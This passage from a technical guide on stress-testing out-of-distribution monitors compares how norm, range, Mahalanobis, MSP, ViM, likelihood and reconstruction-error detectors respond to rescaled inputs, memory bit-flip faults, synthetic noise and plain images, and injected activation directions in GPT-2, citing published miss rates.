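van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example in which ignoring an extreme value may be correct. Two measurements x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label depends only on the sign of x<sub>1</sub>. The input (1, 1000) is then far outside the training data, but a classifier that uses only x<sub>1</sub> still gives the right answer. If x<sub>2</sub> is the temperature on a distant planet, nobody needs an alarm. If it is a medical measurement, a value of 1,000 matters whatever the classifier does with it.

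A classifier that normalises its input gives the same answer for a photograph and a copy with every pixel value multiplied by 2. Both show the same object, so a missed alarm does no harm to the classification. It can do harm when rescaling changes the right answer. If every blood value in a patient's record is ten times the healthy level, a network that divides out the scale may report that the patient is healthy. Operators may also want to know about a unit or sensor-gain error before it causes a wrong answer.

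When scale matters, the monitor should read the input, or the activations before the first layer that normalises each example. The standard deviation that layer normalisation computes is a useful score, and recording it takes almost no extra compute. In the toy model, a monitor can compare the input's squared norm with a threshold that gives 5% false alarms. It can instead check whether any feature is stronger than 1, the maximum in training, which causes no false alarms.

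| Scale factor | Missed by the norm alarm | Missed by the range alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 57% | 22% |
| 2.00 | 22% | 7% |
| 3.16 | 6% | 3% |
| 4.47 | 3% | 1% |

The range alarm does better because it doesn't depend on how many features are active. An ordinary input with one strong feature, even after scaling up, can have a smaller norm than an ordinary input with ten features. In real data, features rarely have such a sharp upper limit, so a range alarm would raise some false alarms and its advantage might be smaller.

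A monitor can score size and direction separately, with a threshold and a share of the false alarms for each. Adding the two scores together can hide a shift that one of them would catch alone. *TERMon* gives a clear example of how combining measurements can do this, using images with severely reduced contrast. At a 1% false alarm rate, the standard deviation of the input alone caught 82.4% of these images. A Mahalanobis distance over eight measurements, including the standard deviation, caught 27.6%, and a score that summed differences between binary codes caught 0.1%. Checking each of the eight measurements against its own range caught 76.2%.

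### Why unfamiliar inputs often have smaller features

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifts such as blur, noise, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new users. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the shifted data from the training data, the closer the network's outputs usually came to a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier means predicting each class in proportion to its frequency in training. Hein's theorem might suggest the opposite, that features grow and confidence rises as inputs move away from the training data.

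Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the features. A trained layer responds strongly to a limited set of directions, and training inputs cause activity mostly along them. With shifted inputs, more of the activity lies outside these directions, so each layer passes on less of it. In the later layers the signal from the input is weak, and the biases largely determine the output. The researchers saw the same pattern in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

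The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. The strength of a feature is roughly the size of the input multiplied by how well its direction matches the weights. Kang and colleagues mostly change the direction, and their theory assumes bounded input size, while Hein and colleagues keep the direction and increase the size without limit. If a shift reduces the match to a tenth of its original value in the bias-free example above, the logits fall from (2, 1, 0) to (0.2, 0.1, 0) and the top probability falls to 0.37. Multiplying that shifted input by 50 gives logits of (10, 5, 0) and a top probability of 0.99.

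A monitor of feature norms thus needs a lower threshold to detect unfamiliar content and an upper one to detect excessive size. If unfamiliar content halves the norm and a faulty sensor doubles it, the result looks ordinary, so the tester should also rescale some unfamiliar inputs.

Kang and colleagues report exceptions to their pattern. Adversarial images of digits had larger features than ordinary digits throughout the network. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur reduced the features, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, enlarged them. Impulse noise also led to higher age estimates, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

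They also use the pattern to make a classifier more cautious. They train a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, which is 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As inputs became more unfamiliar, the network's predictions moved towards these values and it abstained more often. A scaled-up input may well defeat this safeguard, because the input-dependent part of the output grows instead of fading. A tester should run the rescaled ladder on any system that relies on this safeguard.

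### Scale factors below one

Scaling an input down reverses many of these results. In a bias-free classifier, the logits approach zero and the class probabilities become equal in the limit, so an MSP monitor that misses scaled-up inputs can catch scaled-down ones. At a factor of zero, which gives an all-black image, for example, the output depends only on the classifier's biases.

Distance monitors can miss inputs that have been scaled down, because shrinking an input moves it towards zero, which is often close to the mean of the training data. In the toy model, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100 on ordinary inputs, about 1,020 on inputs multiplied by √10, and only 12 on inputs divided by √10. A monitor with only an upper threshold therefore scores the shrunken inputs as more normal than ordinary ones. Yet the toy decoder outputs nothing for them, because every reading falls below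 the bias. Adding a minimum threshold on the distance or the output count would catch this failure.

The ladder should therefore extend equally far in both directions, for example with factors of 0.32, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.16. Many image networks subtract an average value from every pixel before the first layer, so the tester also has to decide whether to rescale before or after that subtraction. Halving the original pixels darkens the picture, while halving them after the subtraction reduces its contrast and leaves the average brightness near its training value. The two tests can give very different results. *TERMon* flagged 76.2% of images with severely reduced contrast but only 5.7% of images with severely altered brightness.

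### Huge activations from memory faults

A hardware fault can change the scale of a network's activity even when the input is normal. Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit number, with eight bits for the exponent. If the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 flips from 0 to 1, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10<sup>37</sup>. Most other flips change the weight far less or bring it close to zero.

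In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) simulated such faults by flipping single bits in the stored weights or activations of networks that classify images or locate objects in them. Only about 1% to 3% of random flips silently changed the result, so they also ran tests that flipped only the three highest exponent bits. For comparison, they added noise or blur to the input images or reduced their contrast.

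Harmful memory faults typically made a few activations enormous, while harmful input faults shifted many activations slightly. The monitor adds up the activity in each channel of a layer and records eleven points of the resulting distribution, from the minimum to the maximum. A decision tree then compares these points with the ranges seen in fault-free operation. The highest points reveal memory faults, and the middle and lower points help reveal input faults.

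With all layers monitored, the detector caught at least 98% of the harmful faults, and at least 96% of its alarms were correct. Monitoring two to four points from two or three layers worked nearly as well. One of the layers usually had to be near the end of the network, because a memory fault can occur anywhere and a monitor cannot detect faults in layers after it. Another belonged in the first half, where it helped distinguish input faults from memory faults. For the object detector Yolo, monitoring 2 of its 75 convolutional layers caught about 97% of harmful faults.

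These results probably overstate how well the decision tree would work as a general alarm. Geissler and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of fault that they tested, so the tests did not include an unknown shift. The numbers of faulty and fault-free runs in their data were also within a factor of two of each other. Where faults are rare, a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

*TERMon* describes a similar test on a small image classifier, with a monitor fitted only to fault-free operation. The testers made 18 damaged versions of the network by flipping between 1 and 500 random weight bits. Eight were practically as accurate as before, and the monitor flagged about 1% of their inputs, the same as for the undamaged network. The other ten lost between 50 and 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 67% to 100% of their inputs. The monitor's eight measurements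 include the largest activation of one layer. Using a Mahalanobis distance over these measurements, the testers detected 66.4% of inputs under heavy damage, compared with only 1.3% when they used the same distance over the average activity of 128 channels.

Rescaling an input does not reproduce this kind of fault, because it multiplies every value by the same factor. Layer normalisation removes that factor, but a single enormous value still changes its output. If one of four activations becomes huge, the normalised activity is close to (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) whatever the other three were. A monitor placed after the normalisation could detect that, even if it missed every rescaled input. To cover memory faults, the tester should multiply single weights or activations as well as whole inputs.

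Some faults produce "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. All the harmful faults that *TERMon* reports for 8-bit weights produced NaN. A comparison such as s(x) > τ is false when the score is NaN, so a simple alarm based on it does not go off. The alarm should go off unless the score is a valid number at or below the threshold.

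## Testing with random noise and other structureless inputs

A noise input lacks the pattern of the training data but, unlike a rescaled input, can have an ordinary size. Testers use the word "noise" for several tests. Pure noise replaces the whole input with random values, so no answer from the network can be right. Added noise is combined with a real input, as in the graded noise of Rabanser and colleagues, and at low strength it doesn't change the right answer. Injected noise changes the activity of an inner layer directly. Plain images, such as an all-black picture, aren't random, but they belong in the same test set because they also lack structure, and some monitors that catch noise miss them.

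### Noise recipes and clipping

Values drawn from a normal distribution can fall outside the valid pixel range of 0 to 1, so most recipes clip them. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), who introduced the ODIN detector in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, drew each colour value of each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clipped it. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, used a standard deviation of 0.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues picked one of seven standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.5 for each image, and separately tested images in which every value was 0 or 1 with equal probability.

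Clipping makes the stated standard deviation misleading. In the ODIN recipe, the limits are half a standard deviation from the mean, so most values are clipped to one limit or the other.

| Noise before clipping | Values at exactly 0 or 1 | Standard deviation after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.05 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0% | 0.29 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 32% | 0.36 |
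| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 62% | 0.43 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 100% | 0.50 |

About a quarter of the pixels in an ODIN noise image have all three colour values at the minimum or maximum, so they are black, white or one of six pure colours. Raising the standard deviation further only makes the noise more like that in the last row. A tester who uses several noise strengths should label each with the standard deviation after clipping.

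Clipped noise also has more contrast than ordinary images. Ray divides the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images by a standard deviation of about 0.20. After that step, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, compared with about 1 for ordinary images, so a monitor that measures only magnitude could pass the test. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 removes most of this difference, and clipping then changes only about 1% of its values. To match a real image's contrast exactly, the tester can shuffle its pixels, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do in one of their tests. Shuffling preserves the colours and the norm but destroys the spatial arrangement.

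Resizing can weaken the noise before it reaches the network. Bitterwolf and colleagues generate noise images at the sizes of ordinary ImageNet files, and the network's preprocessing then resizes these images. If resizing averages blocks of 2 × 2 independent pixels, the standard deviation halves. Blurring weakens the noise much more. A Gaussian blur with a width of 10 pixels reduces the standard deviation of uniform noise from 0.29 to about 0.008, which leaves an almost perfectly grey picture. To make smooth noise, they therefore stretch the blurred values back to the full range from 0 to 1, which produces soft, cloudy patches. The tester should measure the noise at the network's input, after all these steps.

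### Classifier confidence on noise

Liang and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on two kinds of network, each trained once on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and once on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5%. The photographs are crops from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Training data | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Photographs |
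|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 34.7% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 38.9% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 95.4% | 67.8% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 98.2% | 99.2% | 66.6% |

The same monitor on the same architecture misses almost none or almost all of the Gaussian noise, depending on the training data. Noise is easier to detect than the photographs for the CIFAR-10 networks but harder for the CIFAR-100 networks, so a result on one network does not carry over to another.

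The last row also has a surprisingly good AUROC for Gaussian noise, 84%, although the monitor misses 99.2% of the noise images. This can happen when the noise images all get similar scores. If each one had a confidence near the 16th percentile of ordinary images, it would look less normal than 84% of them, but a threshold that flags only the least confident 5% would miss it. A threshold that allowed 20% false alarms would then catch nearly all of the noise. Noise images resemble one another far more than photographs do, so testers should expect a monitor to catch either nearly all of them or almost none, depending on the threshold, and should look at the distribution of scores.

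ODIN improves on MSP by dividing the logits by a temperature of up to 1,000 and by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. The pixel change tends to raise confidence more for ordinary images. In all four rows, ODIN missed at most 1% of either kind of noise. However, Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change separately for each test set, using 1,000 held-out images from it, so ODIN was tuned on the same kind of noise it was tested on. They report that the choice of tuning images appears not to matter much. On the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN still missed between 40% and 57% of the images in each of five sets of photographs.

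### Synthetic images as pass-or-fail tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues used such inputs most systematically, in 17 unit tests of 400 images each. Four tests use pixel noise (uniform, Gaussian, random zeros and ones, and photographs with shuffled pixels). Four use plain images (black, white, a random shade of grey, and a random colour), and four use coloured stripes. The remaining five use smooth random shapes, including blurred noise and blobs.

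They expect a strong detector to pass every test, which means missing at most 10% of the images at a false alarm rate of 5%. Missing 20% of single-colour images might be unacceptable, yet it would barely change the mean over many test sets, so an average would hide the failure. With 400 images, a monitor whose true miss rate is 10% will usually have a measured rate between 7% and 13%, so a narrow pass or fail may be chance. In each of the black and white tests, the 400 images differ only in size and file format, so the test has practically one input and the miss rate is 0% or 100%.

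The table compares four monitors on three classifiers. One classifier is a vision transformer (ViT) first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The other two are versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, one with that initial training and one without. The monitor ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds a "none of these" logit to the classifier, which grows with the part of the activity that lies outside the main directions of the training activity. The last column gives the average miss rate on NINCO, a set of 5,879 individually checked photographs in 64 unfamiliar classes, compiled by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

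| Classifier and monitor | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes | Random zeros and ones | NINCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 51.9% |
| ViT, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% | 32.6% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| ViT, cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46.0% |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% | 0% | 64.7% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 65.4% |
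| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 65.8% |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% | 47.2% |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 41.2% | 41.5% |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44.2% |

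On the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM detects the photographs best but misses every black, white and grey image. MSP, the crudest of the four methods, catches all the plain images on all three networks. It does worse on stripes, which a person would find just as easy. With ImageNet-21k training, ViM, Mahalanobis and cosine no longer fail on stripes on ConvNeXt. MSP improves but still fails, missing 13.5% of them, and the failures on black, white and grey images remain.

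The same contrast appears across all 26 classifiers they tested. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of them, while cosine monitors failed several on only 7. Yet the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance from the overall mean of the training activity, was the best or nearly the best monitor on NINCO for most classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that the distance-based methods can be trusted on black, white and grey images only with a few networks, including vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. But ViM misses every white image on one of these transformers, so even that exception is too broad. On the same transformer, ViM catches every black image, so the 46% of grey images it misses are probably the lighter ones.

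### Newer detectors and more training data

More training data can make the failures worse. Some of the 26 classifiers are vision transformers of the same size that were first trained on huge collections of captioned images with a method called CLIP. The Mahalanobis monitor failed 16 of the 17 tests with one that was pretrained on LAION-2B and then on about 12,000 ImageNet classes, but only 11 without the second stage. The classifier trained in both stages is 87.2% accurate, compared with 86.0% for the ImageNet-21k transformer in the table, yet with the latter the monitor caught every image in the tests shown. A tester therefore has to rerun the unit tests whenever the monitor's underlying network changes, even if the new network is better at its task.

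The choice of score can matter more than the network's size. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested two CLIP models without further training on ImageNet, with text descriptions of the classes in place of a classifier. A plain cosine score failed 15 tests on the smaller model and 14 on the larger. Passing the cosines through a softmax, which compares the best class with the others, reduced the failures to one and zero, respectively. On NINCO, however, both scores performed much worse than the monitors on trained classifiers.

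Ray tested newer and older detectors on one small network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives their AUROC on clipped Gaussian noise, images of house numbers, and 50 CIFAR-100 classes chosen to have no counterpart in the training data.

| Monitor | Noise | House numbers | Unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Logit energy | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
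| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The Mahalanobis distance is again the weakest on noise. The nearest-neighbour method does far better, perhaps because its cosine distance ignores the length of the activity vector. Ray's own detector also sets every activity vector to length 1, then combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores in a small trained network. It reached an AUROC of 1.0000 on noise, but it had already been trained on 2,000 images from the same noise recipe. Its results on the photographs, 0.94 and 0.91, are more informative, although it was also trained on some house numbers. Ray did not test plain images or large networks, so these results don't show whether the newer methods still fail on black, white and grey images.

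### Why distance monitors can miss blank images

Bitterwolf and colleagues report the distance monitors' failures but don't explain them. As with scaled-down inputs, the monitors may fail because the activity is close to the overall mean of the training data. A blank image may activate no class's features, which would leave its activity near that mean.

A Mahalanobis monitor can miss an input whose activations lie at the overall mean. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the spread within classes. In 768 dimensions, an ordinary input has a squared distance of about 768 from its own class mean, because each dimension contributes about 1. If the activations are normally distributed, a 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at about 833. An input exactly at the overall mean has none of this random variation, so its squared distance is just the squared gap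 between the overall mean and the nearest class mean. The monitor raises an alarm only if that gap exceeds about 29 within-class standard deviations. If the gap is smaller, the monitor classifies the input as normal, often with a lower distance than a real photograph would have.

ViM can fail for a related reason. Suppose a blank image leaves all 1,000 class logits at zero and has no activity outside the main directions, so the extra logit is zero too. The "none of these" class then gets a probability of 1 in 1,001. An ordinary photograph with a top logit of 12, an extra logit of 10 and the rest at zero gives that class a probability of about 12%, so ViM scores the photograph as more anomalous than the blank image. MSP does flag the blank image, because equal logits give the top class a probability of only about 0.1%.

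This explanation cannot account for every failure, because the relative Mahalanobis distance also failed several tests on at least 21 classifiers. That method subtracts the distance from the overall mean, which is zero for the blank input, so it should detect a blank that the plain version misses. Some synthetic images must therefore produce activity that resembles a real class in other ways.

Looking at the scores helps tell these cases apart. If blank images score far below the ordinary range, the explanation fits, and a minimum threshold on the distance will flag them. If they score in the middle of the range, no threshold on this score will separate them from ordinary inputs, and the monitor needs a second score such as MSP.

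### Autoencoders and noise

An autoencoder compresses its input into a small code, then reconstructs the input from that code. Random pixels have no pattern to compress, so most of their information is lost. The decoder has learned to produce only one kind of data, so an autoencoder trained on digits, for instance, may reconstruct noise as a blurred digit. A monitor that checks only the code or the reconstruction could then accept the input. Reconstruction error is safer because it compares the reconstruction with the original noise.

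Even a monitor that uses reconstruction error can miss some structureless inputs. Suppose the data have 1,000 dimensions with an average variance of 1, and a linear autoencoder keeps the 50 directions that hold 95% of the total variance. An ordinary input loses the other 5%, so its squared error averages 50. Noise with the same total variance spread evenly over all directions loses 95% of it, so its error averages 950, which the monitor easily detects. If the tester reduces the noise to 23% of its original amplitude, the error falls to about 50, the same as for an ordinary input. Smooth noise that lies entirely within the 50 kept directions has no error at any amplitude. The average training image also has no error, and a plain picture may be close to that average.

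Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, point out another limit of reconstruction. It works well on small pictures of digits, but it is difficult to train a model that reliably captures the variety of larger images. They instead fit a monitor to the classifier's activity in one well-chosen layer, which was always an early one in their experiments. Early layers also seem a natural place to detect noise, because they respond to fine texture that later layers largely average away. Ray's ablation supports this only weakly. Dropping an early layer and keeping only the last lowered the AUROC on noise from 0.998 to 0.986, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of 0.021 between training runs with different random seeds.

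### Likelihood and image complexity

Some monitors use a generative model that learns the distribution of the training data, and score each new input by the negative logarithm of its probability density under that model. In practice, this score often fails to single out inputs unlike the training data. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) recount in *The Signal in the Noise* that models trained on CIFAR-10 consistently assign higher likelihoods to pictures of digits and house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

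One explanation is that likelihood depends mostly on how simple an image is. Earlier researchers found a strong correlation between an image's likelihood and the size of its compressed PNG file. If this holds for synthetic images too, the monitor will easily catch noise, which hardly compresses, but will accept an all-black image and give it a higher likelihood than any photograph. A tester who tried only noise would wrongly conclude that the monitor works.

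Another explanation is that a region of high density can contain very little probability. Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The density is highest at the origin, where its logarithm is about 1,536 higher than at a typical point, but almost all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away. An input at the origin would therefore get the highest possible likelihood despite being very unlike a typical sample. A typicality test addresses this by flagging inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high. Other researchers dispute that this explains the failures and attribute them to errors in the trained models.

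A typicality test can still be fooled by a vector with 55.4 in one position and zeros in the other 3,071, because it has the same density as a typical sample. Bomatter and colleagues therefore look at the individual coordinates. Their model is a continuous normalising flow, a reversible transformation between images and normally distributed noise. If the model is accurate, an ordinary image corresponds to 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One test compares the distribution of these numbers with the normal curve, and it would reject the vector with a single large entry. A second test examines their power spectrum for dominant frequencies, which indicate that neighbouring numbers are related. It would reject normally distributed numbers sorted by size. The final score is whichever result is more extreme relative to ordinary images.

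In experiments with models trained on one image collection and tested on another, this method beat raw likelihood, typicality and a method that combines several likelihood-related statistics. The example shows why a stress test of a likelihood monitor needs inputs that range in complexity from black images through smooth noise to random pixels.

### When noise is too easy

Noise can also make a weak monitor look good, because many simple measurements distinguish noise from real images. One is the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar values in a photograph but are unrelated in pixel noise. A 32 × 32 colour image has about 3,000 neighbouring pairs of values, so the measured correlation for noise will be within about 0.02 of zero, far from the value for nearly any photograph. A monitor that computed only this correlation would catch practically all pixel noise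 without using the network, but it would miss most unfamiliar objects.

Preprocessing can leave a similar clue in natural images. Bomatter and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers compared CIFAR-10 with photographs of faces that originally had a higher resolution. When the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match the faces, their detector had an AUROC of 0.999. When they shrank the faces instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502, about chance. The detector had apparently responded to the blur from enlarging the images.

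A tester can remove the differences that make noise easy to detect one at a time. Matching the noise's contrast to that of real photographs removes the difference in magnitude, and shuffling the pixels of real photographs also preserves their colours. Blurring the shuffled photographs, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do in another test, makes neighbouring pixels similar again. If a monitor catches random pixels but misses the blurred versions, it was probably responding to fine texture. If it catches both, it is less likely to be relying on simple statistics of single pixels and their neighbours.

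### Random directions inside GPT-2

Testers of language models usually inject noise into a layer's activations, because random text is still made of ordinary words or characters. The most obvious kind is isotropic noise, which varies equally in all directions, whereas real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. This difference affects both how much harm the noise does and the chance of detecting it.

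For example, suppose a layer has 100 dimensions. Ten have a variance of 9 each and account for 90% of the total variance, and the other 90 have a variance of 1/9 each. Isotropic noise with the same total variance puts only 10% of its squared length into the ten main directions. If later layers mostly use those ten, the noise will do little damage. But the noise's average squared Mahalanobis distance is 10/9 + 90 × 9 ≈ 811, compared with 100 for ordinary activity, so a monitor that uses this distance will strongly flag it.

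Covariance-matched noise, drawn with the mean and covariance of real activity, has the opposite properties. It puts 90% of its squared length into the directions that matter, and its squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100, the same as that of real activity. A monitor based on a single mean and covariance matrix cannot reliably detect it, because the noise matches real activity in both. A test that used only isotropic noise would therefore give this monitor a perfect score for detecting an almost harmless input, without revealing that it fails to detect a harmful one.

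Experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, confirm that the two kinds of noise have different effects. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* pushed the activity at an early layer in different directions and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities. Pushing in isotropic directions changed the probabilities much less than pushing towards covariance-matched random activity.

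They also found that real activity lies on a plateau. When they rotated it towards random activity without changing its length, the output barely moved until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from covariance-matched random activity, the output changed immediately. Real activity must therefore have some structure beyond its mean and covariance that affects the network's response. A monitor could detect matched noise because it lacks this structure. It might even use the plateau as a score, by pushing the activity slightly and raising an alarm if the output moves too much.

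The same report claimed that directions towards other real activity had more effect than directions towards matched noise. Its lead author later lost confidence in this result because of a flaw in the comparison. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) explain the flaw in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. The direction from the original activity x to a target t is t − x, so moving a fraction a of the way gives (1 − a)x + at. This step removes part of the original as well as adding part of the target. Directions from other sources, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), remove none of the original, so the comparison with them is unfair.

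Lee and Heimersheim instead use the difference between two activations that are both unrelated to the original, which they call a mixture. They tested five kinds of direction at layer 6 on about two million tokens of web text. They took steps of up to 101 in length, while two real activations are about 82 apart on average. The table lists the directions from the smallest average effect on the output to the largest.

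| Direction | Construction | Removes part of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random, with no preferred direction | No |
| Covariance-matched mixture | One matched random activity minus another | No |
| Real mixture | One unrelated real activity minus another | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | Matched random activity minus the original | Yes |
| Real difference | Unrelated real activity minus the original | Yes |

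The two mixtures had almost the same effect, so the earlier advantage of real activity came largely from subtracting the original. These are averages, and Lee and Heimersheim add that the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

### Choosing a baseline for injected noise

A weak baseline can make an ordinary result look like a discovery. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) summarises a finding by Gurnee, who replaced GPT-2's activations at an early layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random vector at the same distance from the original did, and researchers had called the SAE's errors pathological. When Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with the mixtures as baselines, most of the excess effect disappeared, although the gap still varied between layers. At layer 6, the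 errors of several SAEs had nearly the same effect as matched noise.

The choice of baseline also affected the results for individual SAE features. In every SAE tested, feature directions had more effect than isotropic noise. Compared with the covariance-matched mixture, feature directions had more effect in some SAEs and less in others, depending on the SAE's type and active count. SAEs with a lower active count had more influential features.

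Later work has kept the stricter baseline. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses averaged differences between random pairs of real activities, which inherit the covariance of real activity without representing any particular concept. It compares them with contrastive directions, each of which is the average difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as "he" and "she". To keep size out of the comparison, the researchers rotate the activity by an angle θ without changing its length:

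$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \left( \cos\theta \, \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} + \sin\theta \, u \right),$$

where u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to h. They then ask whether an even mixture of two directions must turn the activity further than either direction alone to cause the same change downstream. If only the overall size of a disturbance matters, the answer is no.

Their measure is an exponent that equals 2 when mixtures and single directions are equally effective, after allowing for the strength of each direction. It averaged 2.42 for contrastive directions, 2.28 for frequently active SAE features, and 2.03 to 2.05 for the random and other control directions. An exponent of 2.42 means an even mixture has to go about 6% further than a single direction to have the same effect. The difference is small but consistent, and the result for contrastive directions held in six families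 of language model. This suggests that networks suppress disturbances spread over many features a little more than those along one feature. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) reports a larger gap between contrastive and random directions, but in that paper SAE features, like random directions, needed much larger pushes than contrastive directions.

A random disturbance may leave a network's output unchanged even when an equally large one along a feature makes the network fail, so generic noise is a weak test of harm. The tester should inject both and plot the change in the model's output beside the alarm rate. An alarm on isotropic noise that leaves the output unchanged may be correct, because the activity is unusual, but it does not show that the monitor will catch a disturbance that changes the output.

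Matched noise is most useful for finding out what a monitor measures beyond size and covariance. In the toy model, the 100 input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so matched noise is 100 independent normal values with mean 0.025 and standard deviation 0.127. Its average squared norm is 1.67, the same as for ordinary inputs. The norm alarm misses almost all of this noise, and so does the squared Mahalanobis distance, which averages 100 for both the noise and ordinary inputs. The range alarm never goes off, because a value above 1 would be more than seven standard deviations from the mean. Only the count alarm catches matched noise, as it caught noise of every strength on the ladder.

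An SAE in a real network may not give such a clear signal. The first GPT-2 report mentions in passing that a random direction activated from 10 to 20,000 SAE features, most commonly about 30, while real activity was thought to activate on the order of 100. An alarm for unusually high counts would miss much of this noise, and an alarm for unusually low counts might catch some of it. The researcher was unsure whether it was fair to feed the SAE a bare direction, since its encoder is meant for activity of ordinary size with the usual mean. A tester can avoid that doubt by drawing complete activity vectors with the right mean, covariance and length, and comparing their active feature counts with those of real text.

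## Comparing what the three tests reveal

One test result rarely shows what a monitor responds to. A monitor may flag dense inputs because many features are active, or only because the activity is large. Its results on the other tests can help distinguish between these explanations.

### The toy model's results side by side

The table gives typical readings for several monitors on the toy model's test sets. The dense, rescaled and noise inputs have ten times the ordinary squared norm, and the last two columns use dense and noise inputs scaled down to the ordinary norm. The decoder uses the same bias as in the rescaling test, −0.6. The toy model has no classes, so the row for maximum softmax probability (MSP) assumes an added two-class readout with random weights and no biases. Its two logits typically differ by 2 on an ordinary input.

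| Monitor | Ordinary | Dense | Rescaled | Noise | Dense, ordinary size | Noise, ordinary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the input | 1.7 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Non-zero input features | 5 | 50 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Positive input features | 5 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Active features after decoding | 4 | 36 | 28 | 27 | 5 | 3 |
| Cosine with the average input | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
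| MSP | 88% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 88% | 88% |
| Squared reconstruction error | 1.0 | 22 | 16 | 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The norm changes in the same way under all three shifts. The input count does not detect rescaling, and if it includes only positive values, it is the same for noise as for dense inputs. The average strength of the positive features can separate those two, since it is 0.5 in dense inputs and 0.33 in noise.

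The last two columns show that the decoded count and the reconstruction error depend almost entirely on the input's norm. Both look like the best monitors in the first four columns, where they flag every kind of shift. At the ordinary norm, however, the decoder finds only about five active features in an input that has 50. The reconstruction error rises from 1.0 to only 1.6, which is below the threshold for 5% false alarms. That threshold is a little above 2 because the error varies a lot between ordinary inputs.

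With random weights, the gap between the two logits depends only on the input's norm, so MSP also responds to size, but in the wrong direction, giving higher confidence to larger inputs. In a trained classifier, dense inputs and noise may provide evidence for several classes at once, which would lower the confidence. Only the rescaling result holds for every bias-free classifier.

### Reading the pattern of passes and misses

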